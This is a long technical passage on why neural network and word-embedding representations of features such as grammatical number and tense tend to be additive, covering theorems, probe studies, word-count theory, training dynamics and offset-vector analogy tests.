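Moving from "are" to y₁ can't lower the past score, since "are" already has the lowest one, and moving from y₂ to "is" can't raise it. Both moves are the same vector, so they change the score by the same amount, which must be zero. That puts y₁ at "is" and y₂ at "are". The plural vector x(are) − x(is) therefore points along the plural weights, which also fix its length. The same argument for "was" and "were" gives the same vector, so the interaction term is zero. Adding the plural vector leaves the past score unchanged, so it is orthogonal to the past weights and therefore to the past vector, which points along them.

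The converse also holds. If the code is additive with orthogonal differences, any permitted training set produces the same readouts, and they are correct for all combinations. The difference between a plural point and a singular point is the plural vector plus some amount of the other feature vectors. Because the vectors are orthogonal, Pythagoras' theorem implies that those other amounts can only make the difference longer, so the shortest line between the classes is the plural vector itself. For training to find this vector, the training set needs one pair of combinations that differ only in number. The 2^k combinations form 2^(k−1) such pairs, so a set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations must contain both members of at least one pair.

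### How far the theorem reaches

Uselis and colleagues constructed sets of three-dimensional vectors that represent two features. Linear readouts are right for every combination of the features, but sums of directions explain as little as 32% of the variance in the vectors. The proof has to assume stability to rule out such sets, and they describe stability as an idealization.

The orthogonality depends on the training method. If the code is additive, ordinary linear regression, which fits exact values of 0 and 1 to three forms, gives the right value for the fourth whatever the angle between the directions. Uselis and colleagues similarly note that one can construct correct readouts for additive codes without orthogonality, as long as the training data are varied enough to recover the separate vectors. But cross-entropy is the standard loss for classifiers, and language models train on it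 too.

The paper also acknowledges that its theory holds the network fixed and retrains only the readouts, whereas a real network trains all its layers together, once, on one dataset. The theorem therefore describes what perfect transfer would require, not whether training produces a code that meets those requirements.

Linear readouts can classify every combination of k features correctly only if the space has at least k dimensions, however many values each feature has. This result assumes neither additivity nor a particular training method. Each two-valued feature needs one flat boundary, and the k boundaries together must divide the space into at least 2^k regions, one for each combination. In a plane, for example, three lines create at most seven regions, too few for the eight combinations of three two-valued features. The limit of one feature per dimension therefore applies to readouts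 with a cutoff as well as to exact ones, if they must work for every combination.

If each readout must also give one fixed score when its value is present and another when it is absent, the minimum rises to 1 + k(n − 1). Uselis and colleagues trained the vectors and readouts together in simulations. Training with cross-entropy usually came close to the lower minimum of k, while a loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question needed about 2k.

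### Tests on image models

Uselis and colleagues then measured how close existing image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector, come to this ideal. The CLIP and SigLIP families were trained on pictures with captions, and the DINO family on pictures alone. The test images came from dSprites and two other collections in which every image has known values for features such as shape, size, color and background.

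Averaging the vectors of all images with a value such as "red" gives an estimate of the vector for that value. After the vectors were limited to the directions that probes for the features use and rescaled so that no direction dominated, sums of these estimates explained 40% to 60% of the variance in trained models. The range for an untrained network was 12% to 42%, and every trained model scored higher than the untrained one on the same data.

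Rescaling lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.56 in an invented two-dimensional example where the vectors carry no information about one of the two features. A score around 0.5 can therefore mean that some features add well and others hardly at all. Whether or not that is true of these encoders, a sum of the listed features leaves a large part of their variance unexplained.

The difference vectors of different features had an average absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, or an angle of about 84°. For different values of the same feature, the average was about 0.54. In the untrained network, the average between different features was 0.32, so training seems to make their directions closer to perpendicular. They still overlap more than chance would produce, since random directions in 768 dimensions, a common size for these encoders, would average about 0.03.

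Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. In all three collections, the probes were more accurate on unseen combinations when the encoder's vectors were closer to sums. The pattern held when they varied the share of combinations used for training from 0.1% to 99.9%. This is a correlation across models, and some other property of better encoders might well explain both the higher accuracy and the closeness to sums.

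Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show why the comparison with untrained networks is needed. They simulated networks whose input depended on two hidden variables. With about 100 units, a linear probe could recover both variables almost perfectly even from an untrained network. In a reverse test, they measured how much of the variance in the network's vectors is a linear function of the two variables. At a width of 1,024 units, this share was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for a trained one, and 0.99 for one trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Probes on the two trained networks were equally accurate. Transfer to new conditions also differed between trained and untrained networks, but the difference shrank as the width grew, so good transfer isn't conclusive either.

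### Cross-condition generalization and the parallelism score

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) introduced two measures for the same problem in neuroscience, and researchers now also apply them to neural networks.

Cross-condition generalization performance is the accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions left out of its training data, averaged over the ways of choosing those conditions. For plural, a researcher would train a classifier to separate "is" from "are", test it on "was" and "were", and then do the reverse. Chance accuracy is 50%. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) describes a version for k two-valued variables, in which the classifier is trained at one setting of the other k − 1 variables and tested on the remaining 2^(k−1) − 1 settings.

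The parallelism score compares directions. For plural, it is the cosine of the angle between x(are) − x(is) and x(were) − x(was). The difference between these two vectors is the interaction term, so if both have length L and the score is s, the interaction term has length L√(2 − 2s). A score of 1 means no interaction. A score of 0 gives an interaction term 1.4 times as long as the plural vector, as for four unrelated vectors. (With more conditions, Bernardi and colleagues average over pairs of directions and report the best way of pairing up the conditions.)

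The two measures usually agree, but not always. The code with past at (−0.6, 0.8) is exactly additive and has a parallelism score of 1, yet cross-condition generalization for plural is 50%, because each classifier gets one of its two test forms wrong. High scores on both measures also don't guarantee additivity. With "is" at (0, 0), "are" at (1, 0), "was" at (0, 1) and "were" at (1.5, 1), both scores for plural are perfect, but the interaction term is half as long as the plural vector. The parallelism score ignores differences in length.

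Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys as they responded to four images. The correct responses occasionally changed without warning, so the monkeys had to track which of two sets of rules applied. Shortly after an image appeared, a classifier could read the current set of rules from one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalization there was at chance. When the monkeys made errors, cross-condition generalization for the rules was lower in all three brain areas, while ordinary classification accuracy did not change significantly.

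The same contrast appeared in a small artificial network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. Classifiers could read all 35 divisions from the network's last hidden layer, but only those for the two divisions the network was trained on also worked on digits the classifiers had not been trained on.

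### Evidence from language models

The theorem applies to any vectors, but the networks that Uselis and colleagues surveyed are vision encoders, so we can't infer from their results how nearly orthogonal plural and past are in a language model. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports experiments on transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent factors. Before training, the residual stream had no separate subspaces for the factors. During training, each factor acquired its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, even in models with up to 480 dimensions, which had plenty of room for a less compact code. However, these factors were independent by construction, unlike grammatical features in real text.

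Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied both neuroscience measures to Llama and Qwen models, using a text version of the monkeys' task. The model saw a made-up word such as "baf" or "zir", chose left or right, and read how much money it had won. Each word had one correct response in the first context and the opposite one in the second. The context changed without notice, but a model that had learned the structure of the task could infer from a single error that the correct responses to the other words had changed too. Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if accuracy on the trial right after that error was above chance.

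| | sessions without inference | sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| word: cross-condition generalization | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| word: parallelism score | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| context: cross-condition generalization | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| context: parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |

The word and the context form squares like the one for "be". By the formula above, a parallelism score of 0.966 corresponds to an interaction term about a quarter as long as the difference between two words, while a score of 0.495 corresponds to one about as long as the context vector. Both scores describe roughly the same squares, so the context vector is probably much shorter than the difference between words, and an interaction term of the same size changes its direction more. Even so, a classifier trained on some words to detect the context was right 85% of the time on other words.

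Zeng and Wang also changed the geometry directly by training models to make the difference vectors for each variable parallel, without training them to predict the task's text. This raised the share of sessions with inference from 16% to 43%. The effect was large when they applied the training to the middle or higher layers, but small and not statistically significant for the lower layers. Ordinary next-token training on examples of the task raised the share to 76%. It also increased the parallelism score for context from 0.48 to 0.64, although nothing in that training rewarded parallel directions. The experiment is good evidence that parallel directions help a model apply a rule to new cases. However, the training that made the directions parallel used labels for the context and the correct response, which also gave the models information about the task, so the experiment doesn't cleanly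 isolate the effect of geometry.

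## Why next-word prediction produces sums

In Zeng and Wang's experiment, ordinary next-token training made the context directions more parallel, although the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Most explanations of this start at the model's output, where adding vectors has a simple effect on probabilities.

### Adding vectors multiplies odds

A token's logit is the dot product of the final hidden state h and the token's unembedding vector u. The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1.

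Suppose the only possible next tokens are "is", "are", "was" and "were", and the space has one axis for number and one for tense. Let the hidden state after "Yesterday the keys" be (2, 2).

| | unembedding vector | logit | e to the logit | probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | (−1, −1) | −4 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| are | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.018 |
| was | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.018 |
| were | (1, 1) | 4 | 54.6 | 0.964 |

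The two plural forms have a total probability of 0.982, and so do the two past forms. The probability of "were", the plural past form, is the product of these totals, 0.982 × 0.982 ≈ 0.964. This product rule is exact because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b, so the number axis and the tense axis each contribute a separate factor to the probability of each form.

After "The keys" alone, the hidden state might be (2, 0). The model then gives "are" and "were" a probability of 0.491 each, and "is" and "was" 0.009 each. Adding (0, 2) multiplies the odds of "were" against "are", and of "was" against "is", by e⁴, or about 55. An attention head that attends to "Yesterday" can therefore add the same vector whether the subject is singular or plural. In general, adding v to the hidden state multiplies the odds of token s against token t by e^(v·(u(s) − u(t))), whatever the hidden state was before.

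The unembedding vectors in this example are additive because we chose them that way. To see why training might choose them too, take their interaction term, u(were) − u(was) − u(are) + u(is). A difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens, so

h · interaction = log(odds of "were" against "was") − log(odds of "are" against "is")

If number and tense are independent given the context, the odds of plural against singular are the same in the past as in the present, and the right-hand side is zero. In a model with correct probabilities, the interaction term must then be orthogonal to the hidden state of every such context. If those hidden states span the space, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so the interaction term is zero and the unembedding vectors are exact sums.

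Many contexts satisfy this condition, because the subject determines the number and something else determines the tense. The subjunctive is an exception. After "if she", the next word can be "is", "was" or "were", but hardly ever "are". If the first three have probabilities of, say, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and "are" has 0.0001, the odds of "were" against "was" are 2 to 3, while the odds of "are" against "is" are 1 to 5,000. To produce these odds, the hidden state must have a dot product of about 8 with the interaction term, which is twice the gap between the logits of "were" and "was" in the table. So a model that predicts the subjunctive correctly can't have exactly additive unembedding vectors for "be". But the interaction term can lie in a direction along which the hidden states of ordinary contexts have no component.

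### Word counts that factor

The same argument is older than transformers. Word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) give each word a vector based on how often it appears near other words. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words is the logarithm of how many times more often they appear together than chance would predict. Word2vec gives each word one vector as a center word and another as a neighbor. With enough dimensions, its loss is lowest when the dot product of one word's center vector and another's neighbor vector equals the PMI of the two words, apart from adjustments for how the method weights its training examples.

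Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, trace earlier theories to one postulate about ratios. For our square, it would be that every neighboring word χ satisfies

p(χ | were) / p(χ | was) ≈ p(χ | are) / p(χ | is)

where p(χ | were) is the probability of finding χ near "were". If the two sides are exactly equal and the vectors reproduce the PMI in full, the four words form a parallelogram.

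Arora and colleagues (2016) derived such vectors from a model of text generation in which each word has a position in a hidden space and the text follows a random walk through it, so nearby words tend to appear together. If the space is perfectly spherically symmetric, the dot products of word vectors equal the PMI, and small departures from this symmetry cause limited error. Gittens and colleagues (2017) obtained vector addition by assuming that all words are equally frequent, which is far from true of real text. Korchinski and colleagues object that spherical symmetry would make all the important directions in the PMI table equally strong, whereas the strengths they measure on Wikipedia vary widely.

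They replace the hidden space with a list of binary attributes for each word. Each attribute multiplies the rate at which two words appear together by its own factor. In the simplest version, the factor is 1 + s if the words agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the attribute's strength. Take strengths of 0.5 for number and 0.6 for tense, and a neighboring word that is itself plural and past:

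| | number factor | tense factor | product | logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| are | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| was | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| were | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.88 |

The interaction term of the products is 2.4 − 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.2. The interaction term of their logarithms is zero, because the logarithm turns a product of two factors into a sum. It is also zero for every other neighboring word. If dot products match these logarithms, the interaction term of the four center vectors is orthogonal to every neighbor vector. As with the hidden states above, it must then be zero if the neighbor vectors span the space.

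A transformer contains a version of this calculation. Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no layers, which can only look up a token's embedding and take its dot products with the unembedding vectors. At best, it approximates the log probability of each next token given the current one. Larger models keep this direct path from embedding to unembedding, but their layers contribute much of the prediction. The path then mostly handles pairs of tokens that general rules don't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

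Real word counts are noisy, and real vocabularies lack most combinations of attributes, but neither problem did much harm in simulations by Korchinski and colleagues. They started with the 4,096 possible words that 12 attributes allow, kept a random 15% of them, and added noise. Analogies by vector addition still worked very well once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions.

An analogy can still hold after researchers delete every co-occurrence of the pairs that illustrate it, such as "king" with "queen". With eight attributes, only 1 in 256 entries of the co-occurrence table belongs to a pair that differs only in a given attribute. The other entries still carry information about that attribute, so a model can learn much of what plural means from words other than "are" and "were".

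The forms of "be" satisfy the assumption of separate factors for some neighboring words but not for others. "Yesterday" plausibly raises the rate of "was" and "were" by similar factors. "I" doesn't fit the assumption, because it appears often next to "was" and seldom next to "were", but in the present tense it goes with "am" rather than "is" or "are". Korchinski and colleagues also list words with several meanings as a limitation, and "were" is such a word. Regular past-tense verbs in Spanish or Russian should come closer to the assumption, since the plural ending changes fewer other things about the word.

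The model also gives every word a value for every attribute, even though a word like "key" has no tense. Adding a third value, "none", would solve this, and the theory extends to attributes with more than two values.

Attributes may also be continuous. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the rate at which two months appear together depends only on the time between them, the month vectors lie on a closed loop. It also predicts that year vectors lie on an open curve. Both predictions match word vectors and the hidden states of large language models. English grammar makes tense a choice between two forms, which suits the binary theory. But a past-tense context can also indicate how long ago something happened, and that information need not be represented by a single direction.

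### What training learns from the counts

Fitting the PMI directly works badly in practice. Two words that never appear together have a PMI of minus infinity, and a least-squares fit in a limited number of dimensions uses too much of its capacity on rare pairs. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with 200 dimensions and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, vectors fitted directly to the PMI solved 8.4% of a standard set of analogies, while word2vec solved 68.0%.

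Karkada and colleagues simplified word2vec's loss until they could solve its training exactly. The simplified method fits a different number for each pair. If two words appear together r times as often as chance predicts, the target is

2(r − 1)/(r + 1)

This is close to log r when r is near 1, but always stays between −2 and 2. For the four products in the table above, the targets are −1.33 for "is", −0.50 for "are", −0.22 for "was" and 0.82 for "were". Their interaction term is 0.21, while the difference between plural and singular is 0.83 in the present and 1.05 in the past. A sum no longer fits the targets exactly, but it fits them much better than it fits the raw products. Vectors fitted directly to this target solved 66.3% of the analogies.

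Starting from very small random vectors, the simplified model learns one direction at a time, in order of how much each contributes to the target. Learning time is roughly inversely proportional to that contribution. When the model is trained on Wikipedia, the first three directions correspond to biography, government and geography. There is no reason to expect grammatical features to line up with these directions one by one.

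Karkada and colleagues subtracted the vectors of paired words such as "went" and "going", which contrast the past tense with a participle. The differences behaved like a shared vector plus random noise. The shared vector came mostly from a few of the learned directions, many of which concerned history or change over time. As training added directions, the shared vector at first grew relative to the noise, then shrank relative to it. A longer training run or a larger vector can therefore make a sum less exact.

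The solution relies on the simplified loss, a particular weighting of word pairs, and very small initial vectors and training steps. The loss and weighting differ from word2vec's, but in tests the simplified model learned similar directions and solved nearly as many analogies. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a related analysis to next-token prediction and also concludes that concepts emerge as the main directions of variation in the training statistics.

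### Gradient descent on next-token prediction

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, study the output of a language model directly. They assume that a list of binary concepts identifies each token, and that a context determines some of these concepts but leaves others open. For example, "The keys" determines number but leaves tense open.

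Jiang and colleagues' first theorem concerns contexts that don't determine the value of a concept such as tense. Suppose the model gives the same odds of past against present in all such contexts, whatever the other concepts are. Then u(was) − u(is) and u(were) − u(are) are parallel, apart from any components orthogonal to the hidden states of those contexts. They acknowledge that this condition is strict. It holds for concepts that are independent of one another in the training data, but not for tense in real text, since "The empire" makes a past-tense verb much more likely than "The website" does. The equation earlier in this section needs only a weaker condition, that the odds are the same for singular and plural verbs within each context, even if they differ between contexts.

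Both arguments are weak when the context nearly rules out the words being compared. After "Yesterday the keys", a good model gives "is" and "are" almost no probability, so the odds between those two words hardly affect the loss. The second theorem uses the behavior of gradient descent to cover this case.

If the hidden states are held fixed for one context that needs a plural verb and one that needs a singular verb, good predictions require u(are) − u(is) to have a large positive dot product with the first hidden state and a large negative one with the second. The same is true of u(were) − u(was). Each difference vector is therefore a classifier trained on the same two examples, and gradient descent turns both toward the same maximum-margin direction. The cosine of the angle between them approaches 1, even if number and tense are not independent.

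The difference vectors can be very slow to approach the same direction. Suppose the hidden states are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the two difference vectors start at (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with a cosine of −0.6. Training changes only their first coordinates, because the hidden states are zero in the second. The cosine is 0.8 when the first coordinates reach 3 and 0.98 when they reach 10. But the loss shrinks exponentially as the coordinates grow, so with small steps of fixed size, getting from 3 to 10 takes about a million times as long as getting from 0.5 to 3. The interaction term stays at (0, −2) and becomes small relative to the plural vector only because the plural vector keeps growing. A penalty on large weights, which the theorem does not include, would shrink the interaction term itself.

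The theory also assumes a separate token for every combination of concepts, but "to be" is the only English verb with a separate form for the past plural ("were"). Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that linear structure emerged even when they chose the dependencies between concepts at random, and they confirmed some of the theory's predictions on LLaMA-2. The experiments in *Transformers learn factored representations* also support the idea that next-token prediction is enough to produce this structure, at least for independent factors.

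These proofs treat everything before the output as a single step that produces a hidden state, so they apply only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out. But the evidence for linear features is often strongest in earlier layers. For sentiment, for example, probes and steering work best in the middle layers and become less effective toward the end.

### Hidden layers

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate what happens inside a network during training. They study two binary concepts and track the parallelism score. Let ν be the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of the concept itself, both measured as variance. Under their symmetry assumptions, the score is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), so ν is 0 for a perfect sum and 1 for four unrelated vectors. Their main results are for networks without nonlinear functions, trained on squared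 error, with a readout that is always the best possible one for the current hidden layer. At the end of training, a network with one hidden layer has

ν(hidden) = √(ν(input) × ν(target))

The hidden layer is therefore a perfect sum if either the inputs or the targets are. Tokens enter a language model as unrelated items, so ν(input) = 1, and whether the hidden layer is close to a sum depends on the targets. If ν(target) is 0.04, then ν(hidden) is 0.2 and the score is 0.67. More layers bring the last hidden layer closer to the targets. With four hidden layers the score is 0.86, and it approaches 0.92 as the number of layers grows.

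In next-token prediction, the targets are the statistics of the words that follow. Yang and colleagues warn that the interaction in these statistics can be considerable, because each training example shows only one word drawn from a distribution. Whether ν(target) is small for plural and past depends on the text, and the subjunctive and "I" give reason to expect that it isn't zero.

If the initial weights are very small, the score rises almost to 1, stays there for a long time and only later falls to its final value. The smaller the initial weights, the longer the score stays near 1. If training ends during this period, the sum is better than the formula predicts, so the final value may matter less than how the score changes during training.

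Nonlinear functions make the sum worse. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks, applying either of two kinds of nonlinear function never increases a positive score and usually lowers it. They tested this in Gemma 4 with 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, each based on 80 word pairs. When they removed the nonlinear function from the last block of neurons before the final hidden state, the score rose for all 18 concepts. Probes also transferred better to new cases, but only by about 1 percentage point on average. The result fits the earlier example of a neuron that detects "plural and past" and writes an interaction term to the residual stream.

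### What the residual stream contributes

A transformer can also build sums because each layer adds its output to the hidden state. In "Yesterday the keys", the embedding of "keys" includes the plural direction, and an attention head can copy the past direction from "Yesterday". If the head's output is the same for "key" and "keys", the hidden state at "keys" after this step is exactly base + plural + past, regardless of the word statistics.

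That condition often fails to some degree. How much the head copies depends on a query computed at the noun, which can vary with the noun's number. If the head gives "Yesterday" a weight of 0.5 when the noun is plural and 0.4 when it is singular, the past vector is a quarter longer for plural nouns. That extra length is an interaction term. Layer normalization can have a similar effect, because the scale of a head's input depends on all the features present.

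The model first looks up one stored vector for the whole token "were", before any layer adds to it. The architecture doesn't force that vector to be near the sum of the vectors for plural and past, so any such sum in the embeddings has to come from training.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) make the stronger claim that the architecture makes linear structure necessary. Their central theorem is that any feature a linear map in an attention head or the unembedding can decode lies in a subspace that is the same in every context. But their definition of a decodable feature already requires one fixed linear readout that recovers the feature in all contexts, so the theorem restates its assumption more than it explains why features are linearly readable.

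The definition also doesn't imply that features add. The plural feature meets it even in the code with one unit for each form of "be", and that code is far from additive.

The paper also has a more direct argument for sums. A model may have 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,000 dimensions, so the unembedding vectors can't all be orthogonal. Saurez and colleagues argue that the best solution is to build each token's vector as a weighted sum of shared feature directions, such as plural and past, each of which thousands of tokens could use. However, their proof compares this scheme only with giving every token a separate orthogonal direction. It doesn't rule out 50,000 nearly orthogonal vectors with no common parts, which would easily fit in 4,000 dimensions. Such vectors would lose the advantage shown in the first example, where adding one vector shifts the odds of every past-tense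 verb at once. That advantage seems a better reason to expect shared directions than lack of space.

Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing its linear unembedding with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some other runs, the number embeddings formed a circle and the linear probe succeeded too. So a transformer can solve this task with hidden states that a linear probe can't decode accurately, if its output layer is nonlinear.

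A standard language model has a linear unembedding, so the information that determines whether it predicts "was" or "were" must be linearly readable by the last layer. This constraint is looser in earlier layers, because later neurons can convert a feature from one form to another. Saurez and colleagues note a further exception for features that only affect which positions attention heads attend to, since the model uses those features through a product of queries and keys.

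## Plural and past tense as differences between word vectors

If next-word prediction makes word vectors approximately additive, "walked" minus "walk" should be nearly the same vector as "jumped" minus "jump", because the subtraction cancels the verb's meaning and leaves past tense. Researchers have measured these differences, called offset vectors, since 2013, first in word2vec and GloVe and later in language models. Adding the average plural offset, taken over many words, to the vector for a common singular noun usually gives the vector for its plural. The same method works somewhat less well for past tense. The offsets of individual words can differ considerably from the average.

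### The offset method

To solve "pen is to pens as table is to what?", the offset method computes

x(pens) − x(pen) + x(table)

and selects the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. The prediction is exact when x(tables) − x(table) − x(pens) + x(pen) is zero. This is the interaction term for a square whose two features are grammatical number and the meaning of the noun. Nearly all grammatical analogies have this form. They are evidence on whether plural adds to the meaning of a noun, or past tense to the meaning of a verb, but not on whether plural and past add to each other.

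The prediction for "tables" depends on the example pair, so "banana" and "bananas" would give a somewhat different answer from "pen" and "pens". An alternative is to average the offsets of m pairs:

offset = (1/m) × the sum of (plural vector − singular vector) over all pairs

The average difference between the plural and singular vectors of many nouns equals their average plural vector minus their average singular vector. Adding this difference to the vector for "table" gives a prediction of the vector for "tables" that doesn't depend on a single example pair.

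Mikolov and colleagues made the method popular with a test of about 19,500 questions, often called the Google test. According to *Embedding Words in Non-Vector Space with Unsupervised Graph Learning* (2020), nine of its categories are grammatical and five are semantic, and 56.7% of the semantic questions are about countries and their capitals. The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), from 2016, is more varied, with 40 relations of 50 word pairs each in four groups: inflection ("walk" and "walked"), derivation ("fulfill" and "fulfillment"), encyclopedic facts, and dictionary relations such as synonyms. GloVe's accuracy was 75% on the Google test and under 30% on BATS.

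Newer models show the same difference between grammar and meaning. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2024) reports these BATS scores for the offset method with a single example pair:

| | inflection | derivation | encyclopedic | dictionary relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 23% | 27% | 6% | 2% |
| PaLM-Gecko | 74% | 61% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-ADA-002 | 76% | 68% | 12% | 10% |

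Google's PaLM-Gecko and OpenAI's GPT-ADA-002 are embedding models, built to produce vectors for comparing texts. LLaMA2-7B is an ordinary language model, and its scores are much lower. Averaging the offset over many word pairs raises the inflection scores to 33%, 79% and 80%.

Some relations, such as being opposites, can't have a constant nonzero offset because they hold in both directions. "Possible" minus "impossible" would have to equal "impossible" minus "possible", which is its negative, so the offset would have to be zero. The original test nevertheless includes a category of opposites.

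### What a correct analogy proves

Most implementations exclude the input words from the candidate answers. If the input word "table" is left in, the method often returns "table", because the offset is too short to move the prediction to another word. The exclusion also makes the test easier than it looks, since the plural of a noun is usually among the words closest to the singular.

*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) argues that the test confuses consistent offsets with the tendency of similar words to lie near each other. Linzen proposed comparing the method with simple baselines, including one that ignores the example pair and returns the nearest neighbor of "table". In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, a baseline of this kind scores 13% on inflection for LLaMA2-7B and 27% for PaLM-Gecko. Similarity therefore accounts for more than half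 of LLaMA2-7B's 23% and just over a third of PaLM-Gecko's 74%.

Shafaei-Bajestan, Moradipour-Tari and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization*, ran the comparison for plurals using word2vec vectors for 11,749 English nouns. They added the average plural offset to each singular. With the singular excluded as an answer, the nearest word was the correct plural for 70% of the nouns, compared with 61% when they added nothing. When the singular was allowed, the method returned it every time.

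Adding the average plural offset to a singular noun's vector gives a prediction much closer to the singular than to the real plural, because the average offset is short. In the full set of 14,699 noun pairs, the median length is about 3.3 for a singular, 3.4 for a plural and 2.9 for the offset between them, but the average offset has a length of only 0.64. Adding it to a vector of length 3.3 can turn that vector by at most 11°, while a triangle with the three median lengths as sides puts the real plural about 50° from the singular.

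The short average also implies that the individual offsets are far from parallel. If all the offsets were the same, their average would be as long as each of them. For a large set, the average dot product between two offsets equals the squared length of the average offset, which is 0.64² ≈ 0.41. The squared length of a typical offset is about 8.3, so the average cosine between the plural offsets of two nouns is about 0.05. The formula for the parallelism score then gives an interaction term about 1.38 times as long as a plural offset for a typical square such as "pen", "pens", "table" and "tables", compared with 1.41 times for four unrelated vectors.

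Over thousands of nouns, an average cosine of 0.05 is far more than chance would produce, so even a value this small is evidence of a real plural offset. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a measure that doesn't involve finding the nearest word. The measure compares the offsets of correctly matched pairs, such as "pen" with "pens", with those of mismatched pairs, and a score of 0.5 is chance. The real BATS relations scored above 0.5, with inflection highest, derivation next, and the semantic relations low. Even within a relation, though, the offsets were usually closer to orthogonal than to parallel.

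Scores also depend on the method used to solve the analogies. ACL's *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, a page that collects BATS results, reports that methods using a whole set of example pairs do considerably better than methods using one pair. A low score can therefore mean that the relation is present in the vectors but one example isn't enough to find it.

### Plural offsets differ between kinds of noun

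Plural offsets vary partly with the noun's meaning. When Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues plotted the offsets, nouns for people formed one cluster and nouns for animals another. They sorted the nouns into 411 narrower classes, such as fruits and vehicles, and computed an average offset for each class. To predict the vector for "bananas", they added the average for fruits to the vector for "banana". This raised the accuracy from 70% to 79% when the singular was excluded from the candidate answers. When the singular was allowed, the method was right for only 42 nouns, or 0.4%.

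The true improvement is probably a little smaller than these figures, because the class average used to predict each noun's plural included that noun's own offset. In the smallest classes, which have five nouns, each noun contributes a fifth of the average.

The class averages have a mean length of 1.2, about twice that of the overall average. Squaring the ratio of this length to that of a typical offset gives 17%, compared with 5% for the overall average. An average over a few dozen nouns also retains some of their individual variation, so the part that nouns in a class share is somewhat less than 17%, and most of each offset is specific to the noun.

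The difference between two class offsets is an interaction term. For "banana" and "car", it is

x(bananas) − x(banana) − x(cars) + x(car)

and if the plural of fruits differs from the plural of vehicles, this isn't zero. Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues suggest that the classes differ because groups of objects appear in different arrangements. Cars stand in parking lots and traffic jams, while cherries are in boxes or on plates. In terms of the word counts in the previous section, making "car" plural multiplies the rate of neighbors like "traffic", but making "banana" plural does not. The factor for number then depends on the noun, and the logarithms of the counts no longer add up exactly.

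Plural offsets also vary for reasons that have less to do with grammatical number. Word2vec gives each spelling one vector for all its senses, so the offset from "glass" to "glasses" includes the difference between a material and something people wear. A model that computes a new hidden state for the word in each sentence could represent these senses separately.

A small part shared by the vectors of plural nouns can still be enough to recognize them. When Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues averaged the vectors of all plural nouns, 79% of the words nearest to this average were plural nouns, though they had little else in common. Recognizing plurals by a dot product with a fixed vector only requires the shared part to be consistent, while predicting the full vector for "bananas" also requires everything that changes from one noun to the next.

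They also tried a matrix instead of an offset. A matrix computes each coordinate of the plural vector as a weighted sum of the singular vector's coordinates, so the change can depend on the noun. The matrix predicted the direction of the real plural vectors better than the class averages did, but not their length.

### Building tokens from a base form and an offset

A language model computes its predictions from its embeddings, so researchers can replace the vector for "walked" with the sum of the vector for "walk" and a past-tense vector, then see how the model behaves. Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz did this in *Vocab Diet* (2025) to save space in the vocabulary. GPT-4's tokenizer contains about 24,600 English words as single tokens. Treating "Walk", "walks" and "walked" as variants of "walk" reduces these to 14,300 base forms.

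They represent a word w as a base form b plus one vector for each transformation t that separates w from b:

x(w) = x(b) + the sum of o(t) over all transformations of w

For example, x(walked) = x(walk) + o(past). The vector o(past) is the average of x(w) − x(b) over all pairs in the vocabulary where w is the past tense of the base form b, such as "walked" and "walk". Reif and colleagues used only words with a single transformation, so that other transformations would not affect the averages. They took the pairs from UniMorph, a database of word forms in many languages.

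They then used Patchscopes to check whether the model treats the sum as the intended word. In this method, the researcher gives the model a prompt that repeats a placeholder four times, separated by commas, and replaces the placeholder's vector with the vector under study. If the vector represents "walked", the model should write "walked" next. The model can also write "walk", so this test avoids the main flaw of the analogy test.

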